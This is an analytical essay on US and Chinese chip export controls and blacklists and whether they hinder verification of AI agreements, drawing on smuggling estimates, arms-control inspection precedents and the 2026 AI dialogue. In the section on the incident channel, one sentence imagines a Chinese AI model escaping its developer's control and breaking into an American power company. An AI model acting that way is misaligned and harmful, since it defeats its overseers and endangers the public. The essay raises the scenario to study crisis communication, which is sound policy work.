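A divided supply chain might help verification, because a government may be more willing to accept checks on chips made domestically. Chinese regulators would have no reason to suspect the US government of putting a kill switch in a chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made. China could have a Chinese company write the monitoring software and Chinese engineers inspect it.

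But verification also has to satisfy the inspecting country, which would then have to trust records from a chip designed by the company or country it was checking.

| Chip and location | What the host would fear | What the other side would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre | Hidden tracking, spying or shutdown | That the owner has tampered with the chip |
| Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre | Little from the chip itself | That Huawei built the chip to give false records |
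| Nvidia chip in an American data centre | Little from the chip itself | That Nvidia built the chip to give false records |

Home-made chips therefore mostly replace the host's distrust with the inspector's. This could still be an improvement, because a host that refuses entry can prevent verification altogether, while a suspicious inspector can seek more evidence, for example by taking sample chips apart or adding separate monitoring devices.

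The old, more integrated supply chain was not transparent either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that more than two million TSMC-made chips reached Huawei despite the American ban. Inspectors can examine a shared foundry's records, but those records can be wrong.

The MATCH Act could make Chinese production harder to observe. ASML engineers who service machines in Chinese plants can probably see roughly how many are running. Negotiators softened the bill to require American permission for ASML to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning this work completely. If the US often refused permission, foreign governments would lose an incidental source of information about chip output.

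A divided supply chain makes counting chips and developing monitoring tools more expensive, because engineers would have to do much of the work twice. It also removes one of China's best reasons to refuse entry. The premise holds only if it means that the division makes verification slower and more expensive, not impossible.

### Reasons to hide chips

Nobody has a full count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from partial evidence. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security. The table converts the other figures into numbers of chips by assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, which includes a share of the server's cost.

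| Source | Evidence | Period | Amount | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Mainly public reports of smuggling, turned into a range | 2024 | Not given in dollars | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; middle estimate 140,000 |
| *Financial Times* | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews | About three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion | 25,000 |
| Epoch AI | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion | 75,000 |
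| US prosecutors | Charges against three people | Charged in March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 62,500 |

The figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Prosecutors also have an interest in describing a case as large, and a court has to test their claims. Even so, the lower end of the 2024 range now looks like too low an estimate of the total, because a single case may involve several times that many chips.

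Other prosecutions show how smugglers hide the hardware. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Singaporean prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with lying to server suppliers about where the goods would go.

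American investigators have also been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, over possible smuggling. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. According to Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), officials have since told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the affair, and the smuggling investigation remains open. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the American rule on remote access as the first policy response to the scandal. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

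Hidden chips would be a serious problem for a cap on training. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s running together at full speed, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than a day. However, many of them are probably spread among owners who could not combine them.

A future registry would also expose honest owners of smuggled chips to punishment. Suppose a Chinese company owns 5,000 smuggled accelerators and Beijing signs a treaty that requires every owner to declare its chips. American investigators would learn from the serial numbers which distributor first sold them. The company could then be added to the Entity List, and its supplier could go to prison. The company would have reason to hide the chips even if it had never broken a rule on training AI. An amnesty for declared chips would reduce this problem, but American politicians might find it hard to forgive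 smuggling on such a scale.

Most of this incentive comes from the ban on advanced chips, which applies to unlisted Chinese buyers too. Blacklists also give listed companies a reason to buy through subsidiaries and front companies. Inspectors trying to find out who controls a cluster would have to trace the same ownership chains that the Affiliates Rule was meant to cover.

### Does enforcement build the tools for verification?

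Smuggling has also led Nvidia to build tracking tools that might be used for verification. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software verifies a chip's identity and location for BIS audits, and Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Martin notes that the software is free and open source, so outsiders can examine the code for hidden functions.

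This is strong evidence for the objection. In July 2025 location checks were mainly a proposal in Congress. Within sixteen months Nvidia had announced it would require them for some foreign customers. Without the American effort to catch smugglers, the company would have had little commercial reason to do so. Customers who must install the software to get chips have not freely chosen it, though Nvidia can argue that the requirement fits its 2025 promise because they know the software is there.

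The tool is still far from what a treaty would need. The 100,000 processors are about 0.5% of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted. The requirement also exempts American operators, which own most of the world's AI computing power. China would be very unlikely to accept checks on its own chips while most American chips went unchecked.

Accuracy is also limited to about 20 miles at best, according to the research centre CSET, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, or one data centre from another in the same city. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

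Smugglers can leave the reporting software off, but if inspectors have a list of the chips that should be reporting, they can investigate any that don't. This makes enforcement useful for chips sold from now on, though it does little about those already hidden in China. The net effect of the American controls on concealment is therefore uncertain and depends on whether American operators accept the same checks as foreign operators.

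### The people who would do the work

In March 2025 BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, on the Entity List over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. BAAI protested that the decision had no factual basis. The institute had helped organise a meeting in Beijing a year earlier at which Chinese and Western scientists discussed limits on dangerous AI. BIS had already listed the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 2022 and the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul.

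BIS worries about these organisations because their staff understand advanced models and chips, and a verification project might want to work with them for the same reason. A listing does not forbid Americans to talk to those staff. US export rules generally exclude published research but cover unpublished technical information. An American engineer could discuss a published monitoring design with someone at BAAI, but would probably need a licence to send the unpublished design files or a prototype.

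Organisations often go further than the law requires. In May 2019, soon after BIS listed Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made a similar mistake seven years later. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under US sanctions. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that their handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List and companies with alleged ties to China's military. That would have excluded researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present work at the conference.

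Senior researchers immediately resigned from their roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott (The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reports that the association accused the organisers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026).

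NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. It explained that the database it had linked to covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* reports that the organisers replaced the link with one to the Treasury's sanctions lists. The dispute did not end Chinese participation, as a Peking University researcher is among the tutorial chairs for the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

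This episode supports the objection that blacklists leave most scientific contact legal. The NeurIPS rule was an error, and the organisers corrected it quickly. In addition, a treaty's inspectors would be government officials or staff of an international body, who could work under their own legal protections. The United States has already written a carve-out (an exception allowing a particular activity with a listed party) for technical standards. Huawei's listing had discouraged American engineers from taking part in standards meetings, so in 2020 BIS allowed them to share certain technology with the company there. It later extended the exception to other listed parties.

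But BIS took more than a year to write the first version of that exception, even though American industry badly wanted the work it covered. Researchers who want to test a monitoring device with BAAI have no such industry support. Over-compliance also does damage before anyone corrects it. The Chinese boycott began over restrictions that American law did not require. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects it will be hard to keep basic AI research out of politics from now on.

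Chinese measures have the same effect in the other direction. China barred its companies from supplying TechInsights with data, forbade them to accept foreign export-control inspections without permission, and in August 2026 halted factory visits by American certification bodies. This premise holds and is the one most closely linked to blacklists, though governments could fix this problem more easily than the others.

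### The case that controls make an agreement more likely

Supporters of controls believe all these drawbacks may be worth accepting, because a government rarely agrees to intrusive inspections unless it gets something in return. China has little reason to open its data centres if it can already buy every chip it wants. If controls restrict its purchases, the United States can offer it more chips in exchange for inspections.

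Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies restrict rivals' access to chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. He thought even the coalition's adversaries might eventually do better by accepting this deal than by refusing it.

The argument has a precedent in arms control. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate over them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, which made the policy look like a failure. In 1987, however, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of weapon and allowed on-site inspections. Pressure may therefore damage relations for years and still help produce an agreement, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise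 to power also mattered.

Controls could help in other ways. If they keep China's stock of chips small, inspectors have fewer to count and miss fewer for the same percentage error. Slowing China down could also give American developers more time to test their models, if they used the lead for testing rather than for going faster.

Whether the leverage works depends on what China can get without an agreement and whether it believes American promises. Let V be the value to China of regaining full access to American chips, s the share of that value it can get anyway from its own factories and from smugglers, p the probability it gives to Washington keeping its side of the bargain, and C the cost of accepting the checks. China gains from the deal when

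p(1 − s)V > C.

Suppose V is 100, C is 30, s is 0.4 and p is 0.6. The left side is 36, which exceeds C, so China should accept. If Chinese factories improve and s rises to 0.6, the left side falls to 24 and China should refuse. The left side also falls to 24 if s stays at 0.4 but surprise listings reduce p to 0.4. Chip controls create leverage by making access valuable, but that leverage shrinks as China finds substitutes. Further listings can also destroy the trust needed to use it.

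The record so far is only partly encouraging for supporters. Washington has traded chip access for other things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, and the Trump administration later sought a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales to China. These bargains show that Beijing places some value on chips. But its refusal of the H200 suggests that it values some American chips less than Washington assumed, or fears depending on them. The reported terms of the truces since Busan include no exchange of chips for AI safety checks.

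Congress may also make the leverage harder to use. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, and Senator Elizabeth Warren want to stop sales of advanced chips to China, not trade the chips for inspections. If the Act fixes the ban in law for 18 months, it may slow China, but the president cannot readily offer Blackwell chips during that time in return for access to Chinese data centres.

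### Which premises survive

| Premise | Who supports it | Who disputes it or offers a counterargument | How far it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of hardware | China's internet regulator; Nvidia, which says built-in controls would damage trust in American technology | Representative Foster and other sponsors of the Chip Security Act, who treat location checks as a reasonable safeguard | Yes, for tracking meant to enforce a ban; weakly for blacklists |
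| A divided supply chain | Huang, who says controls spurred Chinese competitors | McGuire, who opposed loosening the controls | Yes, as added cost and delay, partly offset if hosts accept checks on their own chips |
| Hidden chips | Inferred here from the smuggling estimates and prosecutions | Supporters of location tracking, including Avellar and Grunewald | Yes, for chips already smuggled; uncertain for new ones |
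| Lost contact between specialists | The China Association for Science and Technology; Triolo | The NeurIPS organisers, who said their policy was an error | Yes, mainly through over-compliance and limits on unpublished technology |

None of the premises fails completely, but the first three depend more on the chip ban and its enforcement than on blacklists. The leverage argument also supports the chip ban, but it gives much less support to blacklisting a research institute such as BAAI or a teardown laboratory such as TechInsights, because removing either listing would give the other government little reason to open its data centres. Both governments could therefore exempt verification work from their blacklists and keep their main controls on chips and minerals. They would lose little bargaining power and would remove the obstacle that blacklists most directly create.

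## Inspections and safety talks held while sanctions were in force

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its lists covered computers, precision machine tools and chipmaking equipment. During those decades, Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit nuclear missiles and eventually let each other's inspectors into bases and factories, which shows that a technology embargo can coexist with verification. But more recently, Russia and Iran both cut off inspectors after new sanctions, and neither restored full access. Much depended on whether each government had linked inspections to sanctions.

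### The embargo on the Soviet Union

Under their first missile agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union did not need on-site inspections. From 1972 they counted each other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In December 1981, a month after talks on intermediate-range missiles had opened in Geneva, President Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. The talks continued under sanctions but later broke down over missile deployments. The treaty eventually signed in 1987 let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors live beside one at Magna, in Utah, for up to 13 years.

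Inspections began in July 1988. The following month, a new American law barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. The ban was punishment for breaking the embargo: the Japanese company had sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers. The inspections continued, and neither government had made them depend on trade.

One arms control treaty did fail at a time of new sanctions. In January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II missile treaty. A day later he restricted sales of grain and high technology to the Soviet Union. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but the sanctions did not cause its failure, because the invasion prompted both of Carter's decisions. The later cases are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a crisis serious enough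 to bring sanctions may also end inspections.

The Cold War record is only partly reassuring about AI. Inspectors at Votkinsk counted missiles that the Soviet Union had built in its own factories, whereas inspectors in China would be counting hardware that the United States tries to keep out, some of which may have been smuggled in.

The closest Cold War equivalent to a foreign monitoring device in a data centre was a private project. In July 1986 scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. American instruments could therefore operate at a very sensitive site in an embargoed country. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, however, it had the stations switched off during its tests, when they would have been most useful.

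### New START

The 2010 New START treaty capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. For the last six years of that period, inspections continued while Western sanctions over Crimea were in force.

On 8 August 2022, when Washington wanted to resume inspections, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection under a treaty clause that allows temporary exemptions. It complained that Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and that its inspectors had trouble getting transit visas. American inspectors could therefore reach Russia more easily than Russian inspectors could reach the United States. The State Department replied that US sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not stop Russian inspectors from travelling.

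The airspace closures were real, but a flight permit and some transit visas would have solved most of the problem, and Russia did little to obtain them. In November 2022 it postponed a meeting in Cairo on inspections. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole New START treaty, citing Western help for Ukrainian attacks on bomber bases. The travel restrictions were probably more of an excuse than a cause. The United States then withheld its own missile data, calling this a lawful countermeasure under international law. The treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

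An AI treaty could remove this excuse in advance. Chinese inspectors visiting a data centre in Virginia would need visas, a way to pay their bills and permission to bring instruments in and take them home. Some of the best-qualified people might work for the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, which BIS has listed. If the treaty guaranteed travel, payment and equipment for everyone on an agreed roster, a later listing of someone's employer would not stop a visit, though the guarantee could not help if one government wanted the visits to end.

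### Iran

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and unusually intrusive inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. The first Trump administration left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions that year, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 but allowed the extra inspections until February 2021, 33 months after the American withdrawal. It ended them under a law its parliament had passed days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. The law made the inspections conditional on relief for Iran's oil sales and banks. Cameras kept recording for a while, with Iran holding the footage, but in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of them after criticism from the agency's board.

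Basic inspections under an older treaty continued throughout, because Iran had not accepted them in exchange for relief from sanctions. They lasted until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran did not restore the extra access before then.

The Iran case supports both sides of the argument over leverage. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept inspections it had long resisted, but the American withdrawal gave every later negotiating partner a reason to doubt that Washington would keep a similar promise. If the United States allowed Nvidia chip sales to China in return for access to Chinese data centres, and a later Congress banned the chips again, Beijing would have an obvious reason to shut the inspectors out. An exchange of equal checks would be safer, because a change in trade policy would not take away what either side received in return.

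### Talks that China suspended over Taiwan

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and the drug trade. The two presidents agreed that November to resume climate talks, but the military talks resumed only after their summit in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, and they held no more while Joe Biden was president.

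China suspended both sets of talks over Taiwan, not chips. Washington imposed chip controls in October 2022, after Pelosi's visit but before the agreement on climate talks, and Xi still met Biden in Indonesia 38 days later. Four months after China broke off the nuclear talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington restricted HBM 16 days after that, and China responded with its gallium ban but did not withdraw from the joint statement. These few cases suggest that China suspends talks over Taiwan but responds to chip controls with trade retaliation.

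Sanctions on an individual have directly blocked a meeting between governments. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu, a Chinese general, over purchases of Russian weapons. By 2023 Li was defence minister, and when the American defence secretary asked to meet him in Singapore, China refused, citing the sanctions. The two countries' defence ministers met there a year later, after China replaced Li with a minister who was not under sanctions. An AI dialogue would face the same problem if either government sanctioned one of the other's negotiators. A crisis over Taiwan could also disrupt the dialogue, whatever exceptions the export rules contained.

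### The proposal of September 2026

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's talks at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen them.

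Leaving the controls out of the talks made agreement easier in one way, because Washington could discuss accidents without appearing to offer chips in return. But it also meant China would gain nothing on its main complaint. Washington did not offer to trade the controls for inspections, so the talks do not test the argument that the controls give it something to trade.

Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Trump, meanwhile, was resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal. On 24 September MOFCOM confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the existing trade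 consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

During the Cold War, specialist delegations negotiated over missiles while other officials ran the embargo. In New York, Bessent and He discussed AI in the same round of talks as tariffs and the trade truce. They know each other's interests well and can keep a dispute over one subject from spreading to others, but if the trade talks collapsed, the AI meetings might stop too.

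### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel and a continuing dialogue during Xi's visit. They also agreed to work towards a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular working contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

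The two governments described the outcome a little differently. The September wording in the table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Topics named in September | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
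| Incidents | A bilateral channel | A bilateral channel |
| Topics for November | Testing before release, human control, alerts (Bessent) | No official list |

The names differ because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept the usual term. The difference would matter more in an agreement on reporting incidents than in a speech, because the two sides would need to know exactly which systems the agreement covered.

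Chinese state media discussed the missing details more openly than the government did. An account linked to China's state broadcaster said that negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific questions in November, in a commentary that the financial news site Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account wanted the two sides to define a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and set consequences for failing to report them. Enforcing those consequences would require some way to discover concealed incidents, so this suggestion goes further towards verification than anything the two governments announced.

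Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging testing methods would give each side a better idea of what the other considers a safe model, but would not let either check that the other had run the tests.

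### Three days before Shenzhen

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The next day MOFCOM said the rule departed from the consensus Trump and Xi had reached, and threatened countermeasures. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MOFCOM also asked Washington to settle the matter through talks. Neither MOFCOM's statement, as published by Global Times, nor the foreign ministry's response in Xinhua mentioned the AI dialogue. China could have threatened to leave the dialogue, as it had left other talks because of disputes over Taiwan, but it kept its threat general.

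The incident channel was still little more than a promise that day. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and broke into an American power company, a prompt message from Beijing might prevent retaliation, provided American officials believed it. They would want evidence from the computers involved, and the channel has no known procedure for providing any.

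Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

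Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on 20 November. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would be very hard to verify. An inspector can count chips in a building, but even a complete record of a military computer's work might not show whether an officer had weighed the computer's recommendation or approved it automatically.

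Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and he defended the chip restrictions in the same interview. Washington was explicitly keeping the two subjects separate. Beijing has so far acted as if it accepts that separation, though it still objects to the restrictions.

### Whether the November dialogue met

The dialogue seems not to have held a separate session in November. The governments had announced no date by 17 November. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, Gilad Abiri noted only that the two sides had scheduled the session for November. He proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. No separate session had been reported by 5 December.

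The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI, but there is no public sign that specialists worked through definitions or reporting rules. If the exchange was delayed, the chip rule and the crowded summit calendar are both possible reasons, though neither government has blamed the rule.

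On 24 November Caixin also reported that the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed, the company under investigation for smuggling, along with other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. China extended its suspension of the gallium ban the same day. It had probably decided on the extension beforehand, so the timing is weak evidence of how it viewed the listings, but they did not lead it to cancel the extension.

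None of this amounts to verification, since neither country has let the other count a chip, inspect a data centre or test a model. But in the autumn of 2026 the leaders discussed AI safety three days after a new chip restriction. That is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about blacklists, in which any new restriction ends cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept inspectors, because talking requires very little of either country. Both leaders also wanted their summits to succeed, so a listing in a year without summits might do more harm.

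### The exception for technical standards

The exception that BIS wrote in 2020 for standards meetings with Huawei could also help engineers work on verification. Before then, some American companies had held back at those meetings, which left Huawei with more influence over the results. In September 2022, BIS extended the exception to other listed parties and to software as well as technology.

The exception mostly covers technology that BIS controls lightly, and only for work on a standard that the participants intend to publish. Publication suits verification, since both governments would want to read the design of any device they let into a data centre. American engineers could probably use the exception to agree with a listed Chinese institute on the format of a chip's location message, but they could not use it to discuss the restricted design details of an advanced accelerator.

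The exception also does not cover hardware. The table shows how American rules would probably apply at each stage if an American laboratory and BAAI, the listed research institute in Beijing, tried to develop a network tap together.

| Stage | Likely position | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a specification for publication | Allowed in a standards body if the technology is not too sensitive | Nothing more |
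| Exchange unpublished designs outside a standards body | Licence probably needed | An exception for verification research |
| Send a prototype to Beijing | Licence needed because BAAI is listed | The same exception, if it covered hardware |
| Test it there on an advanced Nvidia chip | Licence needed even if BAAI were not listed | Permission for a small number of chips |

The last stage would carry little risk. If BIS allowed 100 accelerators, each running at Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations a second, they could do 100 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^21 operations a day. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take more than three years at full speed. Someone could still study the chips or resell them, so the laboratory would have to account for each one.

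### General licences

A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions carry out a defined kind of transaction without applying for permission. The US Treasury uses them widely. In December 2022 it added general licences for the official business of the United Nations and related organisations to many of its sanctions programmes, so that aid workers and officials could operate in places under sanctions.

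BIS did something similar for Huawei in May 2019, when it issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing networks running and tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. When that expired in August 2020, BIS kept a narrow permanent permission for security research on equipment already in use. American officials had concluded that an unrepaired flaw in Huawei's equipment could hurt its users, including some in the United States. The same reasoning would support telling a listed Chinese developer about a dangerous fault in its AI model.

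A general licence for verification would be quicker than case-by-case approval. It would also reduce over-compliance like that of the NeurIPS organisers, because a university lawyer who can point to a published permission has less reason to forbid a project to be safe. But BIS can withdraw a general licence at any time, and a research partnership that takes three years to build a device would need protection for at least that long. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo.

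Only China can remove its own obstacles. MOFCOM would need either to let Chinese laboratories send data and sample chips to TechInsights or to choose another laboratory that both sides accept. It would also have to approve foreign inspections in advance instead of visit by visit. China's rules already allow exemptions from most of its lists, but officials grant them to individual applicants. The two governments could publish matching permissions on the same day, much as they suspended matching trade measures at Busan.

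### Delisting a police laboratory

In 2020 BIS listed the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science over repression in Xinjiang. Chinese officials said the listing obstructed cooperation on narcotics because the institute was involved in that work. BIS removed the institute from the list on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to resume cooperation against fentanyl.

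China resumed the cooperation. A joint working group on narcotics met in January 2024, and that September China placed controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. American overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, but the benefits of the cooperation are hard to measure because treatment, changes in the drug supply and other causes also affect deaths. The Trump administration was dissatisfied enough to impose tariffs over fentanyl in early 2025.

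Critics in Congress objected that BIS had removed the institute without evidence of better conduct in Xinjiang. The State Department defended the decision as reasonable given what China was prepared to do about fentanyl. Both had a point. Many Americans would accept the trade if it saved lives, but it also showed China that a human rights listing was negotiable in return for something unrelated.

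This could encourage more listings. Suppose a government loses 2 units of value in sales and goodwill by listing a company, and officials see a 30% chance of later exchanging the listing for a concession worth 10. The expected gain is 3, which exceeds the loss even if the company poses no threat. If the other government reasons the same way, both lists fill up with companies that nobody seriously suspects. Beijing created the same incentive when it suspended its listings of American firms during trade talks.

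The forensic institute is weak evidence that this happened in 2020, because BIS listed it more than three years before the bargain and for reasons unrelated to narcotics. The deal more clearly rewarded China for withholding cooperation. China had suspended its narcotics work with the United States in August 2022 over Taiwan, and the delisting helped restore it. A government that expects a reward for resuming cooperation has more reason to suspend it. If delisting became the usual condition for AI talks, China or the United States could suspend them whenever it wanted a company removed from a blacklist.

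### Delisting in return for inspections

In another exchange, removal from the list depended on the reason for the listing. In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for checks on foreign buyers. If a government failed to arrange a requested check within 60 days, BIS would begin adding the buyer to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the buyer to the much stricter Entity List.

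China began to arrange more checks. BIS removed about 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List that December after completing them, and another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the commerce secretary visited Beijing. In this case, contrary to the general claim about blacklists, the threat of one helped to produce inspections. Companies knew they could get off the list by completing an inspection.

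The precedent is limited because American officials were checking goods that ordinary customers had bought from the United States, and China got no right to visit American companies in return. A treaty on AI would need checks in both countries, including at military or state-owned data centres that would not admit inspectors in exchange for a place on an approved list. The method could still help with smuggled chips. BIS could promise not to list a Chinese owner that declared its accelerators and admitted inspectors, provided the owner had not used the chips in forbidden training.

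A standing exception for verification would create fewer bad incentives than either kind of delisting. BAAI could stay on the Entity List and TechInsights on China's unreliable entity list while both worked on a jointly approved monitoring project. Neither government would gain new leverage by listing another organization, because the exception would cover it immediately.
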